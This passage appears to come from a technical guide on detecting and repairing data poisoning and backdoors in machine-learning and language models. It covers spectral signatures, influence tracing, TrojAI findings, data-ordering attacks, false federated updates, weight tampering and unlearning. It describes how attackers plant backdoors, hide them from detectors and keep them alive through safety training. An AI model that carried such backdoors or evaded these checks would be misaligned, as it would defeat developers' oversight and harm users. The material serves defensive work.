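|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million web documents | 250 | 0.1% | 225 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 million web documents | 250 | 5% | 225 | 5 million | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

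The same detector is therefore much more useful on fine-tuning data, where a person could read all 585 flagged examples (last row) in about ten hours.

Running a second detector on the flagged documents can shorten the list, but different detectors often flag the same clean documents. If the second detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean documents and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, only 1,000 false alarms would remain. Overlapping mistakes would leave more. *TraceGuard* ranks examples by six measurements taken inside a model, and clean examples sometimes ranked high on several of them at once.

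Provenance records help more because they let the developer count flagged documents by site. Suppose a site supplied 1,000 documents, of which 50 are altered. The detector with the 0.1 per cent false-positive rate should flag about 45 of the altered documents and one of the clean ones. A site of the same size with no altered documents would average one flagged document, so 46 from one site would be conspicuous even in a list of 100,000 flagged documents. Malicious comments scattered over 250 sites would avoid this check, but if they all contain the same trigger phrase, the developer may still find it by searching the flagged documents for phrases that are rare elsewhere.

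### Tests on a model's internal representations

A model trained on an altered picture may process it differently from a clean one, even if the picture looks ordinary to a person. Tran, Li and Madry published a method for detecting that difference, called spectral signatures, in 2018. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one way to remove suspicious examples before training, although the method requires training a trial model first.

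The developer trains the trial model on the suspect dataset, then records the list of numbers h(xᵢ) that its last-but-one layer gives for each example xᵢ. For all the examples with one label, the developer subtracts the average list and finds v, the direction in which the remaining lists vary most. Each example gets the score

sᵢ = ((h(xᵢ) − average) · v)².

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the final model on the rest.

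This works if the altered examples form a group far enough from the clean ones. If they make up a share ε of the label's examples and lie at a distance d from the clean ones, they add about ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two groups. For v to align with that line, the added variance has to exceed the largest natural variance, σ². At a share of 5 per cent, d must be more than about 4.6σ, but at 0.1 per cent it must be more than about 32σ. Ordinary variation can therefore hide a few altered examples, even when there are enough of them to plant a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a natural feature can also be the strongest feature in the data, in which case the method deletes the wrong examples.

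Language models have made these tests even harder. Draganov and colleagues instructed one model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or hinted at it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. One remaining answer was "59°", in response to a question about converting a temperature. Models from different companies still learned to like the subject.

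The researchers tried eleven defences against this attack, including:

- comparing word frequencies with those of a clean dataset
- having GPT-5.1-mini judge each example after reading a full description of the attack
- having the same model rewrite every answer
- running spectral signatures and three other outlier methods on numerical summaries of the text

None of them reliably stopped the attack. The researchers confirmed that some of the same measures do stop more conventional poisoning.

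They also trained a classifier on examples of known origin to distinguish clean data from data written to favour each of four subjects. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing among the five classes, so its result for a single example is weak evidence, but its results for a thousand examples together might be much stronger. If the 30 per cent held for every class, a thousand examples biased towards one subject would produce about 300 matching classifications instead of the 200 expected by chance, a gap of about eight standard deviations. The developer could then reject the dataset without knowing which examples to remove, but would need a classifier already trained on that kind of bias.

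The conditions behind these results were unusually favourable to the attacker. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of altered examples, so methods that compare examples with their neighbours had no unaltered majority to compare them with. This setup is closer to adopting a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier than to training on a web crawl.

An attacker who controls training can also hide a backdoor from these tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a model trained with an extra penalty whenever its internal numbers for triggered and clean inputs became easy to separate. The penalty made every standard detector in the comparison perform worse. An attacker who can only edit the dataset can't add that penalty, so this failure is less relevant to dataset contamination. However, two common detectors also did little better than guessing on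 the study's language models, even after long training, whereas the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

### Finding the examples that drive an error

If a trial model makes a suspicious error, the developer can ask which training examples caused it. The exact answer would mean retraining the model once without each example, or 100,000 times for 100,000 examples. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that they measure how an output would change if one training example counted very slightly more. The usual formula is

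influence of xᵢ on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ).

Here f is the output being studied, such as the probability of the wrong answer, L(xᵢ) is the loss on the training example, and ∇ is the gradient. H measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ accounts for weights moving more easily in flat directions. A large positive value means the example pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

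Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, but approximations make the method practical. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives a procedure for models that summarise text. The researchers fine-tune a model on the suspect data, score every example and keep the highest-scoring 20 per cent for a second check, which looks at their meaning. Scoring for a model with 400 million weights takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

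Searching by influence assumes that altered examples have an unusually large influence on the model. In a test on instructions written to make a model negative about Joe Biden, *f-INE* (2025) found more than 60 per cent of the altered instructions in the top fifth of its ranking. An earlier method, LESS, found 44 per cent, and a random ranking would find 20 per cent. A developer who checked only the top fifth of the f-INE ranking would still miss up to two in five of the altered instructions.

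Results in other studies range from almost perfect to about the level of chance. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted a backdoor in 5 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then traced its effects with a method that combines gradients with the model's internal representations. The method identified the altered examples with nearly 100 per cent precision, while methods that used only gradients did poorly.

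*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that the choice of f can greatly affect how well a method finds altered examples. In one of its backdoor tests, a method that compares gradients scored 0.095 when f was the loss on the model's whole response, but 0.296 when f was the margin by which the model preferred its chosen answer. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random ranking scored 0.105. Altered examples made up about a third of the top 5 per cent with the margin, 15 per cent with the whole-response loss, and 11 per cent with random ranking.

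Tracing can also repair accidental problems. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searched the last stage of training of OLMo 2, an open language model, without looking for a particular error. It found that distracting material in a prompt could make the model comply with harmful requests, and traced this to flawed examples of preferred answers. Removing those examples reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and switching their labels reduced it by 78 per cent. People still had to decide which of the behaviours the search found were worth worrying about.

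To use most influence methods, a developer must already have an example of the error. In the backdoor experiment, the researchers started from prompts that already contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompt, and the trial model will behave normally on every prompt they try.

### What the 2025 proof guarantees

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim that effectively poisoning a dataset makes the attack detectable. Their test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data.

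For an input x and a possible label y, they compute p(x, y), the share of reference examples that fit the model at least as badly as x does with that label. A low value means that the label is implausible. For each label, the test takes the lower of the two models' values, then keeps the highest result over all labels:

p∩(x) = max over y of min(p_D(x, y), p_P(x, y)).

The test flags x if p∩(x) is at most a threshold ε, because the two models then have no plausible label in common. Suppose x is a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The clean model might give 0.80 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit", while the suspect model gives 0.02 and 0.90. The lower probability is 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit", so p∩ is the larger of these, 0.02, and the test flags the sign at a threshold of 0.05.

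The first part of the proof shows that if the two datasets are independent and the order of examples within each carries no information, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75 per cent at ε = 0.05. The second part shows that an attack that is effective on an input always makes the test flag it. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of an effective attack, which requires the attacker's label to be implausible under the clean model and every other label to be implausible under the suspect model.

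The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the edits or how much computing power they had, which is unusual. But it covers only triggers in data with a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't apply to ordinary language-model pretraining. The guarantee also excludes attacks that add new examples instead of altering existing ones. The developer needs clean data for comparison, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much is enough. The most important limit is that an attack can work quite often without meeting the definition of effective.

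The 9.75 per cent in the first part of the result limits false alarms, although the researchers present the result as a limit on missed attacks. In a web crawl of 100 million documents, it would allow almost 10 million false alarms.

Their measured false-alarm rates were much lower, at most 1.6 per cent for square patches on small photographs and traffic signs. At the highest poisoning rate, the test missed 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of the patched photographs. At the lowest rate, it missed about 48 per cent, although the patch still fooled the photograph classifier 69 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that uses gradient matching. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9 per cent of the attacked images, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

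The inputs in these tests included patched images the researchers had made themselves. A developer would instead have to hold back part of the suspect dataset, train on the rest and test the held-back examples, hoping some carry the trigger. The method would suit a supplier's dataset that was clean last year and has since grown, because the old release could serve as the reference.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

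TrojAI was a multi-year research programme on hidden backdoors, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report of 23 January, explains that it mainly examined finished models because many organisations use models whose training data they never see. Searching datasets for altered examples was largely outside the programme's scope. Its findings are still relevant to developers, who can examine a trial model for a backdoor before committing to the full training run.

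Weight analysis and trigger inversion proved most useful. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best when there are clean and backdoored models to compare, but its accuracy falls sharply as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. A developer who recovers a likely trigger can search the dataset for it, or use it to produce the error that influence methods need.

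Some false alarms came from clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which behave much like planted triggers. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models their makers had tuned them on, and a method that worked for images often needed substantial changes for text.

Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. The programme's testers collected 12 language models whose triggers succeeded less than 95 per cent of the time and ran the leading detectors on them. Four detectors had separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in the official test, but their performance varied widely on the weaker backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, weak backdoors had barely affected the detectors' performance.

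Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use. They say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models because there are too many possible triggers to search, including abstract ideas and the course of a conversation.

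## Telling altered data from interference during training

If a model misbehaves even though its dataset passed every check, either the checks missed an edit, or nobody altered the data and the attacker interfered with the training run. The developer needs to know which, because the repairs differ. Training again on the same data will probably reproduce a problem caused by the data, and deleting data won't help if someone tampered with the training program.

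### What the standard names mean

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning in which the attacker mounts them, either training or deployment. They therefore class data poisoning as a training-time attack, even if someone altered the files months before the training run. *Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, puts the same attack under development. That term covers the engineering environment and the supply chain, where the attacker gets access.

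The terms "altered data" and "interference during training" don't specify when the harm appears. A backdoor planted in March may do nothing until November, when the attacker first uses the trigger.

Both guides separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly. OWASP also counts tampering with the code, settings and libraries that produce the model as model poisoning. Its definition of data poisoning includes fake product reviews that people post while a system is in use, if the system later trains on them.

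The choice of checks depends most on when an attacker has access to the data. Some developers add noise to training data to blur possible triggers, but OWASP points out that this has no effect against an attacker who can edit the data afterwards. The same is true of any check on the data. OWASP therefore suggests a separate, protected training environment, where the developer can run tests after the people who prepared the data can no longer access it.

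### Genuine examples in a harmful order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can damage a model without altering any training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of training on small batches in random order. A single batch can be a poor sample of the dataset, but in a random order the resulting errors mostly cancel out.

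Suppose a model has one weight, with a value of 5. Batch A pulls it towards 0, batch B pulls it towards 10, and each step covers half the remaining distance. Training on A first moves the weight to 2.5 and then 6.25, while training on B first moves it to 7.5 and then 3.75. A hundred B batches followed by a hundred A batches would leave the weight almost exactly at 0, although 5 fits the data as a whole best.

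For a real network, the weights after one epoch are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ gₖ.

Here θ₁ are the starting weights, η is the step size, gⱼ is the gradient of batch j's loss at θ₁, and Hⱼ measures how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same for any batch order. The last term pairs each batch only with the batches before it, so it depends on the order. In the one-weight example, that term equals +1.25 when A comes first and −1.25 when B does.

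The attacker in the main experiments couldn't see the model. During the first epoch, they only watched the batches and trained a smaller model on them. They then ranked the examples by how badly the smaller model predicted them and fed the data to the real model in an order based on that ranking, such as easiest to hardest. The table gives the test accuracy for four such orders on two photograph collections and one set of news articles.

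| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches in a chosen order | 78.2 to 79.7% | 51.5 to 54.0% | 90.4 to 91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new batches | 26.1 to 31.0% | 18.0 to 31.4% | 56.5 to 89.2% |

These are the best results from each run. For the regrouped photographs, the best result came in the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching, and the results in almost all later epochs were close to random guessing.

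In further runs that resampled the data every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points. Regrouping the examples into different batches still lowered accuracy by 55 points in one such run.

A short attack can also do lasting damage. The researchers trained models normally, interfered with the data order only in the tenth epoch, and then returned to random order. One model was still 3 per cent less accurate at epoch 100.

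An attacker can plant a backdoor using only genuine images. They work out how the weights would move if the model trained on images with a trigger and a false label, then search the real dataset for a batch of ordinary images that moves the weights in nearly the same way. In tests on CIFAR-10, a trigger resembling a flag laid over the image produced the attacker's answer up to 91 per cent of the time when the attacker could see the model, and up to 68 per cent when they couldn't. Training on images that contained a trigger gave more than 99 per cent. A pattern of nine white lines worked at most 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for an ordinary model.

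The backdoors that Shumailov and colleagues attribute to ordering also required the attacker to choose which images went into a batch, so some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all. These backdoors are therefore easier to trace than the loss of accuracy, because a log of how often training used each example would show the imbalance.

To control the order of the training data, an attacker needs code in the part of the system that delivers it. The researchers list the operating system, the disk, the program that draws random samples, the storage manager and the software that loads data ahead of time. Someone who can only edit a website or a dataset can't control the order unless the training program reads the files in their stored order.

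### Later work on order

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried a much smaller intervention. They chose 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and moved them to the front of the training order. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 per cent instead of 95.93. Chance may explain part of this difference, because they ran each setting only once and moving 20 images lowered accuracy more than moving 50.

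The same researchers then added 200 artificial images, all labelled as the same digit. In most cases accuracy stayed at about 86 to 88 per cent, even though the training program shuffled all the data. Reshuffling on a machine the attacker can't reach removes a harmful ordering of the data, but the harmful examples remain.

LeDoux (2026) reports a much larger effect in *The Order Is The Message*. The task was arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 9,973, as hours do on a clock. The networks trained on the same 0.3 per cent of possible inputs, the same number of times, in different orders. Networks trained in either of two fixed orders, repeated every epoch, reached 99.5 per cent test accuracy within 659 epochs. Those trained with ordinary shuffling reached 0.30 per cent after 5,000 epochs, and an order designed to be harmful prevented learning altogether.

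LeDoux argues that anyone who influenced a model through the order of its training examples would escape every existing method of auditing data, since each example is legitimate. That is true of methods that check only the examples, but a log of the order would record the interference. The log should cover several epochs, because one of the two orders that worked was a random order repeated across epochs. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher on an artificial task with a very regular structure, and nobody has shown a comparable effect in a large language model.

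Attackers also seem limited in what they can achieve by reordering data. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) proves that, for one family of optimisation problems, training still converges whatever order an adversary chooses, although a bad order can slow it down and reduce accuracy. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that someone is unlikely to be able to reproduce the exact weights of another person's model by reordering data. Reordering is therefore better suited to damaging a model than to controlling precisely how it turns out.

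A developer can make the order of the training data checkable. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes deriving the seed (the starting number for the shuffle) from the dataset itself and a random number. Changing one bit of the data would then produce a completely different order. An examiner with copies of the weights from different points in the run can test whether the weights fit the declared data better in the declared order than in a random order.

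### False updates

In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to, say, 100 phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, and the server averages these updates into the shared model. A phone's owner can send an update that no honest training would produce.

Averaging gives some protection, but an attacker can compensate by sending a larger update. If the server averages 100 updates, a phone can shift the shared model by an amount d by sending an update of 100d. If the server shrinks any update larger than c to size c, that phone can shift the average by no more than c/100. Vassilev and colleagues say that such limits reduce the risk but usually make the model less accurate, and that determined attackers can get around rules for rejecting suspicious updates.

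An attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants to make the shared model worse for everyone. A backdoor requires fewer participants, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors of this kind fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. They last longer in the weights that honest participants' training uses least.

Organisations can also train a model together using cryptographic protocols that compute on their combined data without revealing any participant's data to the others. Some of these protocols are secure only if every participant follows the rules. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) examines what a dishonest participant could do by altering steps of the shared calculation. It distinguishes attacks that would be exposed by a drop in accuracy from those that wouldn't. Hashing everyone's data beforehand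 would prevent neither kind.

### Systems that keep learning from users

Some systems retrain continually on what their users send, so an attacker needs only one or more ordinary accounts. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter, so that other malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to its misclassification.

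Attackers can also influence the data that machines record. Detectors that protect industrial plants often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who feeds in readings that imitate a faulty sensor can teach the detector to accept them, so that it later misses a real attack that looks the same.

This problem develops faster in chatbots that update during a conversation. In most of the tests in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against models that kept updating than against frozen copies of the same models.

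An attacker who sends bad data to a system that trains on incoming messages is still poisoning its data, but the system may learn from the messages before anyone can check them. Even a short delay between collection and training lets the developer inspect the data. If the system collects a day's messages and trains on them overnight, for example, the developer can hash the collection, record its source and search it like any other dataset.

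### Edited weights and tampered code

An attacker can also change the weights themselves. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that even an attacker who can change anything in a dataset can only influence the trained model. An attacker who can write to the weights file controls the model directly and can replace it entirely.

In TrojNN, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a trained network, works out a trigger from its weights, and retrains the network with outside data that contain the trigger. Those examples are not in the original dataset, so the developer would not find them by searching it.

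Other attacks change the process that produces the weights. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off some neurons at each step. An attacker who controls the randomness can choose neurons whose absence makes the model worse at recognising particular classes. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the network's structure, for example when a company trains models for customers. Vassilev and colleagues call robust protection against such tampering by suppliers an open problem, partly because the randomness of training makes it hard to verify in the way other software is verified.

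### What each attack leaves behind

The table compares the attacks from the developer's point of view. A hash here means one that the developer recorded before the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Trace | Would file hashes show it? | Would provenance records show it? | Would content checks show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering stored data | The dataset, or a source before collection | Changed, extra or missing records | Yes, unless the edit came before the first hash | Often, if the edit broke the chain of records | Sometimes |
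| Changing the order of examples | The program or storage system that delivers the data | Only the order in the training log | No | Only if they include the order or the seed | No |
| Repeating or leaving out genuine examples | The program or storage system that delivers the data | Unequal counts in the training log | No | Only if they include what training actually read | No |
| Sending false updates | One or more participants in shared training | Unusual updates, if the server keeps them | No | They can show who took part, but not whether an update was honest | Not by checking data, though tests on updates catch some |
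| Feeding a system that learns from users | User accounts | The messages, if the system stores them | No, because the messages were bad on arrival | They can show the account and the time | Sometimes, if the check comes before the update |
| Editing weights | The saved model or the training code | A changed model file or program | Yes, for the model file, but not if the edit came before its first hash | Yes, if no recorded run produced those weights | Not by checking data, though tests on the model catch some |

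Only the first row describes dataset contamination. Even perfect dataset hashes would not detect the attacks in the other rows, so the developer also has to hash the finished model and the training code and log what each run read. OWASP recommends recording hashes of the approved weights right after training and comparing them before deployment and at every update.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the road-sign model from the earlier sections starts reading stop signs that have a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. The developer has photographs that reliably produce the error. Before changing anything, they should save copies of the model, the dataset, the code and the logs, because a repair may destroy the evidence.

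The developer first compares the hash of the model in use with the hash recorded at the end of training. If they differ, someone replaced or edited the model after training, and restoring the original file may be enough to fix the error. The developer then checks the dataset against its signed list. A mismatch shows that the data changed after signing, but not that the change caused the error.

Even if every hash matches, the data may have been bad before the first hash was taken. An intruder may also have swapped the training copy during the run and then restored the genuine files, so the next check uses the log.

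**2. Compare the training log with the signed list.** A useful log records the hash of every example in the order the model trained on it. With 12,170 photographs and ten epochs, the log should have 121,700 entries, and each hash on the signed list should appear ten times. A hash that isn't on the list means training used an unapproved file. Unequal counts suggest someone repeated or left out examples, though an ordinary bug or an interrupted run can also cause them.

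If the counts are right, the developer checks the order by rerunning the shuffle with the recorded seed. Some harmful orders are obvious without the seed, such as one that fills a batch with a single class. With ten equally common classes and 32 examples in a batch, the chance of this in a random batch is about 10 × 0.1³², or 1 in 10³¹. Sorting examples by loss is less obvious, but the loss will rise or fall steadily within each epoch instead of fluctuating.

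An intruder who controls the program that writes the log can falsify it. A log that matches the list is therefore weaker evidence than one that doesn't, unless a separate machine wrote the log or an examiner can check it against weights saved during the run.

**3. Training a small model on the same data.** The developer trains it on a different machine, with a fresh copy of the code and a new shuffle of the data. If the small model also misreads signs with stickers, the cause is probably in the data, because the two runs had little else in common. If both runs began with the same pretrained weights, the weights could also be the cause.

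A small model can be a reasonable substitute for a large one, because Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of altered documents was enough to plant a backdoor in every model size they tried. But the small model must train on all the data. Developers usually give smaller models less text, and the smallest model in that work would ordinarily need only about 5 per cent as much as the largest. A random 5 per cent sample would contain about 12 of the 250 altered documents, far too few to plant the backdoor, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the data were clean.

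If the error doesn't appear, the developer should repeat the run before blaming interference. Suppose an altered dataset produces the backdoor in 60 per cent of runs. The chance of it not appearing in any of three runs is then 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. The developer can also test whether the small model can learn this kind of error by training it on a separate copy of the dataset in which a few hundred photographs have a harmless mark and a false label. If it doesn't learn to associate the mark with the label, its normal behaviour on the original data is little evidence that the data is unaltered.

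**4. Retraining on a trusted subset.** This run uses only data from sources with few writers and good records. Comparing it with the previous run gives four possible results.

| Same data | Trusted subset | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error appears | No error | The cause is in the data that the developer left out |
| Error appears | Error appears | The trusted data, the starting weights or the shared code are at fault, or the error comes from an ordinary shortcut |
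| No error | No error | Someone interfered with the original run or edited the weights, or the small model can't learn the error |
| No error | Error appears | Chance, or a misleading pattern in the trusted data that the other data had diluted |

The first result doesn't prove malice. Perhaps the city's road workers put yellow stickers on speed-limit signs, and the buses photographed hundreds of them. The records may show whether the stickered photographs came from one annotator or one day. The developer can also trace the error to individual training examples, a technique that Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics.

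To find altered examples in the excluded data, splitting it by source is safer than splitting it into ten parts and training a model on each, especially if the developer adds one source at a time back to the trusted data. The ten-part split works if the altered examples are all in one part. But if 250 altered documents are spread evenly, each part has only 25, and every model may behave normally. The developer would then clear all ten parts.

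### Quarantine and restoring an earlier version

During the diagnosis, the developer should take the model out of use or restrict it to tasks where the error can do no harm. The developer must also stop automatic retraining, or the next version may learn from the same data. It should quarantine the suspect batches so that nobody can train on them but investigators can still read them. It can then use the records that link data to models to find which other models need the same treatment.

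If the developer kept earlier versions of the dataset, restoring one is usually the fastest repair. OWASP recommends dataset versioning and rollback so that a team can find a bad change and undo it. For a system that learns from its users, the developer also needs regular copies of the weights and the messages received since each copy. They can then restore the weights from before the attack, remove the malicious messages and retrain on the rest.

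An earlier version of the model helps only if it was saved before the problem began. If the altered examples were in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model is unaffected, and the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without them. If they were in the pretraining data and that data was shuffled, they are spread throughout the run, and almost every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) will have learned from some of them.

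Even so, an early checkpoint may be good enough. If 250 altered documents are scattered evenly through the training data, a checkpoint saved 30 per cent of the way through has learned from about 75 of them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a developer might continue from that checkpoint on cleaned data and save almost a third of the cost. Other behaviours may need fewer examples, so the developer would have to check that the new model doesn't show the error.

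After interference with training, the developer needs to clean the training environment rather than the data. The developer should change the passwords and keys, reinstall the software, fix whatever let the intruder in, and then continue from a checkpoint that investigators have dated to before the intrusion.

### Does further training remove the damage?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers would prefer to fix the one they have. The simplest method is clean fine-tuning, which continues training on data the developer trusts, but evidence that it works is mixed.

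Backdoors can survive retraining, as the sticker detectors in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network did. Vassilev and colleagues describe later "latent" backdoors designed to survive this kind of retraining. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied the usual safety training. The hidden behaviour often remained, most persistently in the largest models.

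Many networks contain neurons that output zero whenever their input is below a certain level. If a neuron responds only to the sticker, it outputs zero for every clean photograph. The gradient for the weights connected to it is then also zero, so clean training leaves them unchanged. Real backdoors are rarely this separate from the rest of the network, which may be why clean training often weakens them gradually. The same mechanism would also explain why backdoors in federated learning last longest in the weights that honest participants use least.

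Work since 2024 suggests that whether the effects of altered data persist through later training on clean data depends on what the model learned. Such training weakened the backdoors of Souly and colleagues only slowly, but it removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data even strengthened a backdoor, although the model saw that data in the same training run rather than afterward.

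Training directly against the bad behaviour works better, and the developer of the road-sign model can do this because they have already seen the error. They can photograph stop signs with yellow stickers, label them correctly and add them to the fine-tuning data. This may fix the error with yellow stickers but leave a second, unnoticed trigger in place.

### Making a model forget

Other methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. OWASP describes fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons that the model doesn't need for its normal work and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean photographs would remove a sticker detector that training on clean data can't change. An attacker could defeat fine-pruning if the trigger relied on neurons that the model also uses to recognise ordinary signs.

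In selective amnesia, the developer first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor. They then train it on a small set of clean examples with correct labels to restore its normal ability. The backdoor doesn't return because the data used in the second step don't contain the trigger. According to OWASP, the method needs as little as 0.1 per cent of the original amount of training data and was about 30 times as fast as training from scratch on MNIST.

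A network can quickly relearn a small task such as recognising handwritten digits. A large language model has learned far more than a thousandth of its data could restore, so erasing its abilities before retraining it would be a drastic way to repair it.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that the model has forgotten it, since ordinary tests won't reveal a surviving backdoor. Retraining from a clean starting point without the suspect data avoids this problem, but the new model can still learn a backdoor from any altered data left in the training set.

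The developer can reduce the risk from the remaining data by splitting them into separate parts, training a model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote. Vassilev and colleagues list several such defences with mathematical guarantees. Although splitting is a poor way to find 250 scattered documents, it is good at preventing harm from them, because each model may train on too few of them to be affected. Each model will usually be less accurate, however, because it trains on only a fraction of the data. OWASP adds that the protection weakens as the number of altered examples grows.
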